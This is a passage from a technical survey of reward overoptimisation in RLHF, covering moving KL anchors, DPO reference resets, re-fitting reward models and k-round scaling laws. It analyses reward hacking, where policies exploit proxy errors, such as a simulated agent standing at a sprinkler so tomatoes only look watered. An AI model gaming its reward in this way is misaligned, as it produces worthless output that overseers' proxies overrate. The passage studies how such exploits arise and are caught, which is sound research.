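| Rounds of 0.19 nats each | Independent directions (nats) | Repeated best-of-2 (nats) | Normal distribution, one direction (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 4 | 0.77 | 1.8 | 3.1 |
| 10 | 1.9 | 5.9 | 19 |
| 16 | 3.1 | 10.1 | 49 |

Sixteen rounds equal best-of-65,536, slightly beyond Gao and colleagues' best-of-60,000.

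Repeated best-of-N increases the pressure on the proxy faster than repeated updates under a fixed penalty. Sessa and colleagues show that best-of-N solves the penalised problem when the reward is log v and the penalty is 1/(N−1). But v is a rank relative to the anchor, so moving the anchor changes the reward too. Measured in the original ranks, successive rounds of best-of-2 have strengths of 1, 2, 4 and so on, which total 1,023 after ten rounds, compared with 10 for a fixed score and the same starting penalty.

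The experiment used a T5 language model on a summarisation task, with a reward model that judges whether one text follows from another. The method trains the policy to produce in one draw what best-of-N would have selected. With the anchor fixed, the proxy score levelled off, sooner for N = 4 than for N = 8 or 16. With the anchor moved every 1,000 steps and N held at 2 or 4, the score kept rising. Plotted against distance from the original model, the reward ranks of the moving-anchor runs lay on essentially the same curve as those of the fixed-anchor runs, so the small steps changed how far along the curve the policy went rather than the curve itself.

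That experiment measured only the proxy, so it doesn't show where the true quality of the summaries peaked. Sessa and colleagues warn that too large an N eventually causes overoptimisation. In their iterative version, the developer doesn't have to choose N in advance, but N also no longer limits the outcome.

A pull back to the original policy would limit the cumulative drift. In *Faster WIND*, Yang, Mei and colleagues (2024) analyse what iterated best-of-n converges to. If each round starts only from the last, the policy converges to an equilibrium of an unregularised game in which policies compete to produce the higher-scoring reply, and there it gives only top-scoring replies. If each round also mixes in some of the original policy, the process converges to the equilibrium of a game with a KL penalty for moving away from that policy.

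The same device works for the penalised updates above. If each round raises the updated policy to the power 1 − w and multiplies it by the original policy to the power w, the accumulated strength s follows s_new = (1 − w)(s + 1/λ), which settles at (1 − w)/(wλ). With w = 0.1, s can never exceed what nine unmixed rounds would give. So w limits the total shift, and choosing w raises the same difficulty as choosing a fixed radius.

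### Why developers move the reference anyway

A fixed reference policy can stall training, which gives developers of reasoning models a separate reason to move it. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), training on tasks with checkable answers slows down after a few hundred steps, when the accumulated divergence from the fixed reference starts to dominate the objective. To avoid this, the ProRL method periodically replaces the reference with a recent snapshot of the policy.

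Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, give a theoretical basis for resetting the reference model. They construct a case in which the original model needs at most about six tries to produce an optimal reply, yet plain policy-gradient training makes optimal replies exponentially rare while the average reward rises. The gradient then almost vanishes and training stalls. Penalising distance from the original model doesn't prevent this, because getting within ε of the best reward requires a penalty weight of order ε, which is too weak to keep the policy close to that model early in training. Resetting the reference allows a strong penalty in every round, which makes each round easy to solve. For the policy classes they analyse, the successive rounds still reach the highest reward available.

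Their theorem takes the reward as given. If the reward is a proxy with an exploit, the policy with the highest reward uses that exploit, and a method that reliably reaches the global optimum will find that policy.

Practical reports differ on how safe resets are. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) describes a run whose validation score on Codeforces programming problems fell sharply when training continued without a reset, and other runs in which progress stalled and the KL divergence suddenly jumped. Training became stable again after the researchers reset the reference and the optimiser's internal state together, so the result does not isolate the effect of resetting the reference.

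*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, treats a policy's growing distance from its frozen reference as a warning sign. In the failure it calls reference drift, the training reward climbs steadily while a held-out score falls, typically between steps 100 and 300, and the divergence grows without limit. The guide recommends a penalty weight of at least 0.001. When the reference is meant to preserve the original model's abilities, it recommends tightening the penalty or stopping earlier rather than refreshing the reference. Refreshing also resets the measured divergence to zero, so a developer who logs only the distance from the current reference no longer sees the cumulative shift.

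### Moving the reference on fixed preference data

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) shows the effect of a moving reference when the human labels stay the same. DPO trains the policy on pairs of replies without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) explains that DPO solves the exponential formula above for the reward, giving an implied reward of λ·log(π/π_ref). Training adjusts the policy π until these implied rewards predict which reply people preferred.

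DPO still overoptimises. Rafailov and colleagues trained models of 1 to 6.9 billion parameters with seven penalty settings and had GPT-4 compare their summaries with human-written ones. The win rate rose and then fell as the policies moved further from the reference. With the loosest penalties, the models performed best after training on a quarter of the data.

*Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2024) updates the reference during DPO and two related methods, either by blending the current policy into it at every step or by copying the policy over it at fixed intervals. On general-assistant training with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 base model, copying every 32 steps raised the length-controlled win rate on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark from 18.2% to 27.7%. Results on narrower tasks were mixed. With a 6.9-billion-parameter model on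 Reddit summaries, copying every 512 steps won 49.4% of comparisons with plain DPO and lost 41.0%, whereas blending won 40.0% and lost 47.8%.

They also measured overoptimisation directly. For a range of penalty weights, they plotted GPT-4's quality ratings on 150 provocative prompts against the divergence from the original model. Near the original, quality was the same with fixed and moving references. It declined earlier with the fixed reference, while the moving reference reached a higher peak at a greater distance.

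Gorbatovski and colleagues found that weakening the penalty alone did not match the moving reference. If every stage fitted the same preferences perfectly, K resets would give the same policy as ordinary DPO with a penalty K times weaker, and sweeping the penalty should have traced the same curve. They attribute the difference to the optimiser. As DPO grows confident about its pairs, the loss surface flattens, and training can no longer reverse an early fall in the probability of both the preferred and the rejected replies. The lost probability goes to replies outside the data. Resetting the reference returns every implied reward to zero and restores the curvature. In a toy problem with 100 random seeds, DPO with either kind of reference update put less probability on sequences outside the data than plain DPO did.

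If that account is right, moving the reference corrects a fault in how DPO moves away from it but doesn't remove any bias in the preferences. If people favoured longer replies in the dataset, training still rewards length after the reference has moved. The evidence also depends on GPT-4 as the judge, a limitation Gorbatovski and colleagues acknowledge.

Other experiments also suggest that the route matters for real networks. Ackermann and colleagues found that resetting the reference led to flatter regions where the reward model was more accurate, and improved results on Reddit summaries. In Sessa and colleagues' tests on a 7-billion-parameter Gemma model, training with an anchor that was a running average of the policy reached the same proxy score as replacing the anchor every 50 steps, with clearly less divergence from the original model.

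Chen, Wang and Yan (2026), in *Extreme Region Policy Distillation*, pushed reuse much further by training two small reasoning models repeatedly on one fixed batch of answers to 1,000 prompts. The models often needed dozens of updates to learn all they could from the batch, after which the policy drifted and performance levelled off. Tighter KL limits only made performance level off at a lower point. When they trained a fresh copy of the starting policy to imitate the over-trained one within a trust region, it performed as well or better while diverging much less. This means that much of the first policy's movement had not improved performance. The tasks were mathematical problems with checkable answers, so the experiments are more about unnecessary divergence than about a wrong proxy.

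### Repeated improvement on a fixed dataset

Offline reinforcement learning lets us compare one constrained step directly with many. The learner has a fixed record of states, actions and rewards from an earlier policy and cannot gather more. It estimates Q(s,a), the return from taking action a in state s and then following a given policy, and shifts the policy towards actions with high estimates.

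*Offline RL Without Off-Policy Evaluation* (Brandfonbrener, Whitney and colleagues, 2021) compares three schedules. The one-step version estimates Q for the data-collecting policy and improves the policy once. The multi-step version re-estimates Q for each new policy and improves again. The iterative version alternates single gradient steps on the estimate and the policy. All three penalise divergence from the data-collecting policy, which stays fixed. This would make repetition harmless if the Q estimate also stayed the same, but the learner re-estimates Q from the same data every round.

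The table gives scores on simulated robots, averaged over ten seeds, where 100 is roughly expert level. "Medium" data came from a partly trained policy and "random" data from an untrained one.

| Task and data | One step | Multi-step | Iterative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah, medium | 55.6 | 40.8 | 47.4 |
| Walker, medium | 85.6 | 75.9 | 75.4 |
| Hopper, medium | 83.3 | 53.0 | 54.2 |
| Half-cheetah, random | 6.9 | 13.7 | 16.3 |

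One step also beat most of the best published results for iterative methods on the same benchmark. In *You Only Evaluate Once*, Goo and Niekum (2021) proposed a method that estimates values only once. They expected it to be a baseline that iterative algorithms would beat, but found it competitive on a subset of the tasks.

Brandfonbrener and colleagues trace much of the failure to what they call iterative error exploitation. Let ε(s,a) be the error that the limited data introduces for one state and action, and assume that it stays the same whichever policy the learner evaluates. Then

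$$\hat Q^{\pi}(s,a)=Q^{\pi}(s,a)+\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\,\varepsilon(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

The errors act exactly like an extra reward. Each improvement makes the policy better at collecting that reward, which moves it further from the data, into regions where the errors are larger. For a single reply, γ is zero and the formula reduces to a reward model's score, which is the true value plus an error.

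They illustrate this with a small grid world containing one good state worth 1 and many bad states whose rewards are random, with mean −0.5 and standard deviation 1. A bad state that the learner has seen once has about a 7% chance of looking better than the good one, so when there are many bad states, a few will look better. Repeated improvement on the same 100 recorded trajectories spread those overestimates across the grid, and in the run they show, the policy after one improvement step had the highest true value.

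Repeated updates help when the data covers the possible actions well, as in the random half-cheetah dataset, because later estimates then carry more signal than noise. When the researchers mixed random and medium data, a surprisingly small share of medium data was enough for the one-step method to outperform the iterated one. They have no theory that predicts the share at which this happens.

To separate the effect of reusing data from the effect of distance, they trained new Q estimates from scratch on held-out records from the same data-collecting policy. These estimates did not show the same upward bias, but their squared error still tended to grow as the evaluated policy moved away from the data. Fresh data from the old policy therefore removes the bias from repeatedly optimising against the same errors, but the estimate is still poor where the policy has moved. An accurate estimate there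 requires data from the updated policy.

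## Re-fitting the proxy on outputs of the updated policy

A team doing steps 3 to 5 of the loop (sampling, labelling and re-fitting) has to decide which outputs to compare, whether to collect new labels or re-use old ones, how much earlier data to keep, and which policy to start the next round from.

### A toy case with two exploits

Take a policy with three possible outputs. A is a good answer, and X and Y are worthless answers that the proxy overrates.

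| Output | Starting probability | Proxy score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.989 | 1 | 1 |
| X | 0.01 | 3 | 0 |
| Y | 0.001 | 4 | 0 |

A proxy could easily be this wrong. If the team labelled 100 outputs of the starting policy, there is a 37% chance that none of them was X and a 90% chance that none was Y. The proxy's score for an output that was never labelled would be a guess based on other outputs.

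Suppose the penalty is λ = 1 per nat and the anchor moves to the updated policy after each round. Each round multiplies an output's probability by exp(proxy score), then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. In the first round, the weights before rescaling are 0.989e ≈ 2.69 for A, 0.01e³ ≈ 0.20 for X and 0.001e⁴ ≈ 0.05 for Y, so A's probability is 2.69/2.94, or 91%. This step is 0.11 nats, smaller than that of best-of-2. If the team never re-fits the proxy, A's probability falls to 51% after the second round and below 8% after the third, while the average proxy score rises from 1.02 before the first round to 3.47 after the third.

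Suppose the team labels 100 fresh outputs after each round and re-fits the proxy. Assume for simplicity that one labelled copy of an output is enough to correct its score. After the first round, X makes up 6.8% of outputs, so the sample almost certainly contains it. Y makes up 1.9%, so there is a 15% chance that the sample doesn't contain it.

| Share of A after round | No re-fit | X and Y both caught after round 1 | Y missed after round 1, caught after round 2 |
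|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91.3% | 91.3% | 91.3% |
| 2 | 51.0% | 96.6% | 69.7% |
| 3 | 7.5% | 98.7% | 86.2% |
| 4 | 0.5% | 99.5% | 94.4% |

When the sample misses Y, one more round raises Y from 1.9% of outputs to 28%. The next 100 labels are then practically certain to include Y, so the loop corrects itself, but only after a round in which more than a quarter of the outputs were worthless. Recovery is also slower than the damage. The old proxy scored Y 3 points above A, so the ratio of Y to A grew by a factor of e³ in one round. The corrected proxy scores A 1 point above Y, so the ratio falls by only a factor of e per round.

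### The condition for catching an exploit while it is rare

The toy case generalises. If an exploit makes up a share p of the policy's outputs, the chance that n labelled samples all miss it is

$$(1-p)^n\approx e^{-np}.$$

This is 5% when np = 3, so an exploit with a share below about 3/n has a fair chance of escaping. The next round then multiplies its share by roughly

$$g=\exp\!\Big(\frac{r_{\text{exploit}}-r_{\text{typical}}}{\lambda}\Big),$$

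where the r's are proxy scores, as long as the exploit stays rare. By the next batch of labels it can therefore reach a share of about 3g/n. The loop catches exploits while they are rare only if 3g/n is small, which means that the growth factor per round must be small compared with the number of labels.

The next table gives each exploit's share of outputs after one round, assuming it starts at the detection limit of 3/n and all the other outputs have equal proxy scores.

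| Gap in proxy score (λ = 1) | Growth factor g | Share at the next check, 100 labels | Share at the next check, 1,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.4 | 19% | 2% |
| 3 | 20 | 38% | 6% |
| 5 | 148 | 82% | 31% |

The growth factor rises exponentially with the gap, while extra labels help only in proportion to their number, so each additional point of gap takes e times as many labels to offset. An exploit with a gap of 10 points that starts at one in 100,000 outputs would appear among 1,000 labeled outputs about 1% of the time, yet it can make up 18% of outputs after one round. A heavier penalty slows this growth considerably. Setting λ = 2 cuts Y's growth factor from 20 to 4.5.

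A hard cap on the KL divergence protects better than a penalty here, because its protection doesn't depend on how highly the proxy rates an exploit. With a cap of δ = 0.02 nats, an exploit that makes up 3% of outputs can reach at most about 7% in one round. At 7%, a batch of 100 labels would miss it less than once in a thousand times. The cap limits the share an exploit can gain but does little to limit its growth factor. An exploit that starts at one in a million can still grow nearly 3,000-fold, to about 0.3%, within the same 0.02 nats.

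All of this relies on a single label being enough, but a reward model trained on many comparisons may not change its score for an output that appears once. If it needs five copies of Y, the first batch of 100 labels contains that many only about 4% of the time, and the 3 in the condition has to be larger.

### Which outputs to compare

RLHF labels are usually comparisons, and comparing two copies of the same exploit gives no information about its true value. Useful pairs compare an exploit with a good answer. To find a rare exploit, it is better to draw both outputs from the current policy. After the first round of the toy case, 3.4% of pairs drawn this way compare Y with A, versus 1.9% if one output comes from the original policy. To correct a policy that has already collapsed into an exploit, it is better to include an output from the original policy. After three rounds without a re-fit,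 91% of these mixed pairs compare an exploit with A, versus 14% of pairs drawn only from the current policy.

Robotics and control researchers have run into the second situation. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) starts from a hand-written reward function and learns a correction to add to it. In one of its four simulated tasks, an agent should water all the tomatoes in a grid, but the hand-written reward is higher when more tomatoes look watered, and standing at the sprinkler makes them all look watered. An existing repair method, which draws its comparisons from the policy that optimises the current proxy, got stuck on this task. The agent headed for the sprinkler in every run, and the runs differed only in the few tomatoes it watered along the way. The labels favoured runs that watered more of those, so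 the correction raised the reward for that corner of the grid and gave the next policy no incentive to go elsewhere.

Their own method, preference-based reward repair (PBRR), compares runs of the current policy with runs of a separate reference policy, which can be mediocre. It fits a correction to the hand-written reward, using a training loss that keeps the correction near zero where that reward already ranks a pair correctly. Where the reward ranks a pair wrongly, the loss encourages lowering the reward of the worse run more than raising that of the better one, which directly targets overrated behaviour. With a standard loss, performance was less stable and lower in all four tasks.

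The other tasks were setting pandemic lockdowns, dosing insulin and steering self-driving cars at a motorway on-ramp, with three random seeds each. After two re-fits, PBRR was well ahead of every alternative in three of the tasks and level with the best in the traffic task, and by the end no alternative had beaten it in any task. One alternative used the hand-written reward unchanged and penalised distance from the reference policy. Its comparison with PBRR is the closest available test of a fixed limit on distance against repeated re-fitting. It did worse than PBRR even though Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues chose its distance measure and penalty weight using the true reward. The reason was that the reference policies were too poor for staying near them to be a good strategy.

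They also prove that if a round of this loop leaves the policy unchanged, the policy is at least as good as the reference. By then the team has compared the policy's runs with the reference's, and the re-fitted proxy agrees with every comparison. If the reference were better, the proxy would give it a higher score, and maximising the proxy would have changed the policy. The proof assumes noiseless labels, a comparison of every pair of runs and a policy that fully optimises the proxy. The result is also weak when the reference is mediocre, because it guarantees only that the policy does at least as well.

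### Re-weighting old labels instead of buying new ones

New labels cost money, and statisticians have a standard way of making old ones stand in for them. If the labelled outputs came from the original policy π₀ and the proxy should be accurate on the current policy π, each labelled example gets an importance weight of

$$w(y)=\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}.$$

The re-fit gives more weight to outputs that the current policy π favours. With unlimited data from π₀, the average weighted loss equals the average unweighted loss on data from π.

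Re-fitting helps only if the reward model is too limited to be right on all outputs. The weights on the training outputs then move its errors to outputs that the policy no longer produces. A model flexible enough to fit the truth everywhere would learn the same function under any weights.

Designers of proteins and materials have used the idea to keep a prediction model honest while a search moves away from its data. Fannjiang and Listgarten (2020), in *Autofocused oracles for model-based design*, re-train the model after every step of the search, on the same measurements with new weights. They track how much information survives with the effective sample size,

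$$n_e=\frac{\big(\sum_i w_i\big)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

n_e ranges from about 1, when one example carries nearly all the weight, to the number of labels, when all weights are equal. For large samples it is about n/C², where C is the coverage coefficient from the first section, so it shrinks as fast as the earlier bound loosened. In the toy case without a re-fit, n_e for 1,000 labels from the original policy falls to about 605 after one round, 19 after two and less than 3 after three.

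Fannjiang and Listgarten tested the method by searching for materials that stay superconducting at higher temperatures. Newly designed materials had no real measurements, so they used a model fitted to 21,263 known superconductors as the ground truth. They trained the prediction model on simulated data resembling the lower 80% of those materials, and the search had to go beyond them. They ran six search algorithms ten times each, with and without re-weighting. Among the candidates with the highest predictions, re-weighting raised the median ground-truth temperature for every algorithm, by 8 to 33 kelvin. For an algorithm with a built-in trust region, the median rose from 51.5 to 76.4 kelvin, and the chance that a top candidate beat the best training example rose from 0.11% to 3.78%.

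Re-weighting did not remove the need for a trust region. One algorithm without one ended up where the prediction model's typical error was 27,493 degrees. Re-weighting reduced this to 9,500 degrees, which is still far too large to be useful. Fannjiang and Listgarten recommend combining the two, because limiting the search also limits the weights. In a one-dimensional test, re-weighting helped little when the data already covered the best region, or when they were too far from it or too noisy to be informative.

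### Importance weights in RLHF

Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, apply the same correction to reward models. A labelled comparison involves two replies, the winner y_w and the loser y_l, so its weight is a product of two ratios:

$$w=\frac{\pi(y_w)\,\pi(y_l)}{\pi_0(y_w)\,\pi_0(y_l)}.$$

The chance that a labeller prefers one reply to the other appears in both the numerator and the denominator, so it cancels. The remaining probabilities come from the two language models, so no new labels are needed.

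Their error bound shows the cost. Let W be the largest weight, N the number of labelled comparisons, C_ℓ the largest possible loss on one comparison, and R_N a measure of how flexible the class of reward models is, which shrinks as N grows. With probability at least 1 − q, the re-weighted reward model's loss on the current policy exceeds the best achievable loss by at most

$$4W R_N+W C_\ell\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{N}\ln\tfrac{2}{q}}.$$

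Both terms go to zero with unlimited data. An unweighted fit has no such guarantee, since it converges to the model that is best for the original policy.

At any practical N, though, W determines whether the bound is informative, and W grows with cumulative shift. Since the KL divergence is an average of log(π/π₀), at least one reply has a ratio π/π₀ of at least e^KL. A comparison between two copies of that reply has a weight of at least e^(2KL), which is about 55 at 2 nats and 485 million at 10 nats. In the toy case, the weight for comparing Y with Y is 344 after one round and about 381,000 after three. The second term of the bound shrinks with the square root of N, so offsetting a factor of 344 requires 344², or about 118,000, times as many labels.

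Reweighting also can't correct the score of a reply that was never labelled, so if Y is missing from the original 100 labels, its score after the re-fit is still a guess. The theory requires only that the original policy give every reply some positive probability, which language models do, but a rare reply can still be missing from a finite sample. The experiments used 278,496 labelled pairs, enough to include an exploit with a frequency of 1 in 1,000 several hundred times. An exploit with a frequency of 1 in 10 million would probably be absent.

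Ackermann and colleagues flatten the weights in all their language-model runs to reduce variance. They cap the ratio at 10 by mixing 10% of the current policy into the denominator, then raise the result to the power 0.001. The largest weight is therefore 10^0.001 ≈ 1.002, and a comparison that has become e¹⁰⁰ times less likely under the current policy still gets a weight of about 0.9, so these re-fits are very close to training on the old data with equal weights.

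The method as a whole nonetheless did well. It trains the policy in stages, re-weights and re-fits the reward model before each new stage, and moves the KL anchor to the latest policy. The evaluation used an 8-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard to measure how often the policy's replies beat reference answers.

| Model and task | Ordinary RLHF | Three stages with re-weighting |
|---|---|---|
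| Pythia 1B, Reddit summaries | 62.9% | 73.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, Reddit summaries | 80.5% | 89.6% |
| Pythia 2.8B, Reddit summaries | 47.3% | 75.4% |
| Pythia 6.9B, Reddit summaries | 64.9% | 79.8% |
| Pythia 1B, short chatbot replies | 21.3% | 24.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, short chatbot replies | 66.1% | 69.5% |

Only the first row averages several seeds. The two extra re-fits add little time, lengthening a full run from 549 to 653 minutes. When GPT-4.1 Nano supplied both the labels and the verdicts, the win rate rose from 57.0% to 70.4%.

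An ablation with a single seed suggests that most of the gain does not come from re-weighting. Ordinary RLHF won 59.6% of comparisons. Moving the anchor while keeping the original reward model raised that to 67.5%, and the full method with three stages reached 71.7%. The moving anchor alone therefore accounts for about 8 of the 12 points. The remaining 4 may come from the weights, or from the fresh training run, which gives the policy a reward model with somewhat different errors. Flattening the weights with powers between 0.001 and 0.03 gave win rates from 70.0% to 74.3% with no clear trend, as one would expect if the weights mattered little. Better evidence for the weights comes from a two-dimensional toy problem, where Ackermann and colleagues used them unflattened with a tiny reward model. The policy came close to the optimum in three stages, while ordinary training stalled.

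### Which data and reward models to keep

A team that buys new labels each round risks losing evidence about earlier exploits if it trains the proxy only on the latest dataset. In the toy case, if the team catches both exploits after round 1, they become rare again, and by the end of round 3 Y makes up 0.27% of outputs. A batch of 100 fresh labels then has a 76% chance of containing no Y. A proxy trained from scratch on a batch without Y has no evidence against it and may overrate it again, which would bring the exploit back.

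Wolf and colleagues tested this choice along with the others in the most systematic experiment on iterated RLHF among the studies discussed here. In each of four rounds, a 410-million-parameter Pythia policy answered 1,000 instructions twice, and a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model labelled the pairs. Proxies with 70 million parameters, or 160 million in some runs, were trained on those labels, always from the same untrained state. The policy then trained against the proxy for 6,000 steps. Almost every configuration had eight seeds, but the one that restarted the policy and used only the latest data and proxy had four.

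They compared three ways of combining the data:

- training on the latest 1,000 instructions only;
- drawing an equal sample from every round, with the total held constant;
- pooling everything.

Pooling, sampling, and using the latest data alone all did much better than a single round, and unlike the single round they kept the gold score positive at large distances from the original model. Pooling did best, most clearly between 50 and 200 nats, and led from the second round on. Sampling did slightly better than using the latest data alone.

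When trained on only the latest data, the proxy in round 4 had no more labels than the proxy in round 1, so its advantage must come from which outputs were labelled. Pooling had four times as many labels by round 4, and Wolf and colleagues attribute its extra advantage to quantity, in line with the finding of Gao and colleagues that more data reduces overoptimisation. They didn't run a single round with four times the labels from the original model, so it is unclear how much of pooling's lead a larger first batch would have achieved.

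Since training on a growing dataset takes more compute each round, they also tried keeping the old proxies instead of the old data. They averaged the scores of all the proxies, took the lowest score, or averaged the proxies' weights into a single network. With 70-million-parameter proxies, averaging scores or weights gave little or no advantage over using only the latest proxy. With 160 million parameters, averaging scores and taking the lowest score both worked much better and came close to pooling by the fourth round. Taking the lowest score is appealing in the toy case because an exploit then succeeds only if every proxy overrates it. One proxy trained on Y is enough to protect against it, even if later proxies overrate Y again.

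### Where the next round starts

In the toy case, restarting from the original policy avoids carrying an undetected exploit forward. Suppose the first re-fit caught X and missed Y. Continuing from the latest policy takes Y to 28% in the second round. Restarting, with the same penalty measured from the original policy, leaves Y at 2%, so the next batch of labels is another chance to catch it while it is rare. If the re-fit caught both, restarting brings A to 99.6% at once, compared with 96.6% for continuing. The drawback of restarting every round is that the policy never gets further than one round of optimisation can take it, however many rounds are run.

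This fits Wolf and colleagues' earlier finding that restarting was more robust. Combined with pooled data, restarting gave the best gold score at a given distance. The continued policies overoptimised again in the second round, and their average gold score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth, while runs that restarted with the same data scheme improved every time.

Wolf and colleagues attribute the failure to a loss of variety. After long optimisation, the policy's replies had become so uniform that later training had little variation to learn from, and pairs of nearly identical replies teach the reward model little. They also tested a compromise that starts each round from a weighted average of the previous round's starting point and its result. This recovered on average, but not in the seeds that had overoptimised most badly. It improved a lot with the larger proxy, and Wolf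 and colleagues suspect that it might match restarting after more rounds.

Ackermann and colleagues also continued from the latest policy, and their runs kept improving. With one seed, the win rate rose from 68.6% after two stages to 74.9% after five, then levelled off. Their results probably differ from those of Wolf and colleagues because of how far the policy moved in each stage before the re-fit. Ackermann and colleagues used a penalty of 0.05 per nat, 500 times that of Wolf and colleagues, although the two reward scales may differ. Continuing from the latest policy seems safe as long as that policy has not already overoptimised, which a team without a gold model would have to check some other way.

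Whether to update the KL anchor is a separate decision from whether to re-fit the reward. Some of the methods that Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues compared with PBRR re-fit the reward every round and also penalise distance from a reference policy. They built two versions of each method, one that keeps the reference fixed and one that replaces it every round with the policy just learned. Their main results use the fixed versions, which PBRR matched or beat in all four tasks. With a poor reference, the fixed version has the same dilemma as a fixed radius. In the moving version, the penalised steps compound as described in the previous section, and only the re-fits guard against a large cumulative shift.

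### What four rounds leave behind

In Wolf and colleagues' best configuration, the gap between proxy and gold scores narrowed over the four rounds, and the gold score at a given distance improved. The gains became small after the third round. Some overoptimisation remained in every design they used.

A second measurement shows why it might persist. Wolf and colleagues compared the full distributions of proxy and gold scores, which reveals disagreement about the highest-scoring replies that an average would hide. In every round, the two distributions moved closer together until the policy's replies resembled those the proxy had learned from, then moved apart again as training continued. These changes were steepest in the first round. Each re-fit had made the proxy reliable near the previous policy, but 6,000 training steps under a penalty of 0.0001 per nat were enough to move the new policy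 beyond that region. A shorter round would have stopped before that point.

When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trained policies for longer on the final repaired reward, performance stayed the same or improved in the traffic and pandemic tasks but eventually deteriorated in the insulin task. PBRR sets no explicit limit on how far the policy moves, so the length of training had served as the limit, and the insulin repair was good only up to roughly that length.

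In both sets of experiments, the reward that generated the labels also scored the results. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues added random noise to the labels, while Wolf and colleagues used labels that were correct by construction. A reply that exploits an error in the gold model counts as a success, so the experiments can show how re-fitting deals with exploits of the proxy but not how it deals with exploits of the labeller.

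## Choosing how many rounds to run and how far to move in each

A team with a fixed budget for labels and computing can spend it on a few long rounds or many short ones. In 2022, Gao and colleagues gave the earliest quantitative treatment of that choice by extending their single-round scaling law to repeated rounds.

### A formula for k rounds

The single-round law for reinforcement learning was

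$$R(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\log d),$$

with d again the square root of the KL divergence from the original policy. The formula is purely empirical. The researchers tried several shapes on curves from many runs, varying the size of the proxy and the number of labels, and kept the one that fitted and extrapolated best. A single value of α worked for every proxy size, so only β had to change. The formula has an infinite slope at d = 0, and they warn that it probably fails near the origin. They claim a true advance prediction only for the best-of-n formula, which they chose from data up to about 6 nats and then tested at 10.

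The slope of the curve is α − β log d − β. Setting it to zero puts the peak at

$$d^*=e^{\alpha/\beta-1},\qquad R(d^*)=\beta d^*.$$

Now suppose a team splits the distance d into k equal rounds, and each re-fit makes the proxy as reliable around the new policy as the first proxy was around the original. Each round adds (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)), and k of them add up to

$$R_k(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\log d+\beta\log k).$$

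For the same total distance d, the gold score is therefore βd log k higher after k rounds than after one. There is still a peak, but it is k times as high and occurs at k·d* instead of d*. With illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.5, one round peaks at d = e ≈ 2.7, or about 7 nats, with a gold score of 1.4. Four rounds peak at d ≈ 10.9, or about 118 nats, with a score of 5.4.

This scaling does not depend on the logarithm. If a round of length s yields a gain f(s), and every later round follows the same curve, then k rounds covering a total distance d yield k·f(d/k), which is the original curve stretched k times in both directions. The k-fold gain comes entirely from the assumption that every round is as good as the first.

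The formula also gives a best length for each round, about 7 nats with these constants, regardless of the number of rounds. The error bound from the first section stops guaranteeing anything at 2 nats, so a team that follows the formula is relying on the proxy to generalise well beyond its data, as it did in the experiments used to fit it.

Taken literally, the formula also implies that splitting a fixed total distance into more rounds always raises the score. At a total distance of 2.7, the score is 3.2 with four rounds and 7.6 with a hundred, and it keeps growing without limit as rounds are added. Gao and colleagues say that the result can hold only up to some maximum number of rounds k, because very short rounds fall in the region near the origin where the fit is doubtful. They also tried replacing log d with log(1 + d), which makes the initial slope finite and keeps the score from exceeding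 αd, or 2.7 in the example, however finely the distance is split. That version extrapolated much worse to long distances, though, so neither is a good guide to very short rounds.

### Do later rounds gain as much as the first?

The assumption that α and β stay constant is the weakest part of the extension. Gao and colleagues found that a 6-billion-parameter policy started out better than a 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less from optimisation against the same proxy, although both peaked at almost the same KL divergence. A policy that has already had a round of training also starts out better, so it probably has less left to gain.

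The other assumption, that distances add, matters less than it seems. Gao and colleagues adopted it because KL grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, as it does when every step points the same way. If the rounds moved in independent directions, the peak would lie elsewhere but be just as high:

| Rounds | Peak gold score | KL at the peak, same direction (nats) | KL at the peak, independent directions (nats) |
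|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | 7.4 | 7.4 |
| 2 | 2.7 | 30 | 15 |
| 4 | 5.4 | 118 | 30 |

A team that used total KL to decide when to stop would get very different answers from the last two columns, even if every round worked equally well.

Neither column applies if each round restarts from the original policy, because the distance then returns to zero. Each round's score follows the single-round formula with that round's constants, so it improves only if re-fitting improves them. A team that restarts would need to cut β from 0.5 to about 0.24 to match the score of 5.4 from four continued rounds. The plateau that Wolf and colleagues saw after about three rounds doesn't directly contradict the k-round formula, because their best runs restarted every time.

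Their continued runs did worse, which is also consistent with the formula. With the illustrative constants, a round that moves more than about 55 nats lowers the gold score, and repeating such rounds lowers it further. More rounds help only if each one stops while the gold score is still higher than when that round began.

The runs of Ackermann and colleagues, which continued from the latest policy with much shorter moves, match the formula's set-up more closely. Their gains in win rate were far from constant, at 8.9, 3.1, 2.7 and 0.5 points from one stage to five. Win rates flatten as they approach 100%, but the pattern is the same after converting them to log-odds, which a Bradley–Terry model treats as score differences. The gains are then 0.39, 0.15, 0.14 and 0.03. These results come from a single seed. The later stages also re-weighted old labels instead of using new ones, so the gains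 might last longer in a loop with fresh labels.

### The error that α captures

Gao and colleagues draw one more conclusion from the k-round formula, which is that re-fitting does nothing about the kind of error captured by α. They have in mind a proxy that equals the true value plus independent noise. Choosing outputs by their proxy score then partly selects for lucky noise. If both parts are normally distributed, the expected true value rises by only

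$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{true value})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{true value})+\mathrm{Var}(\text{noise})}$$

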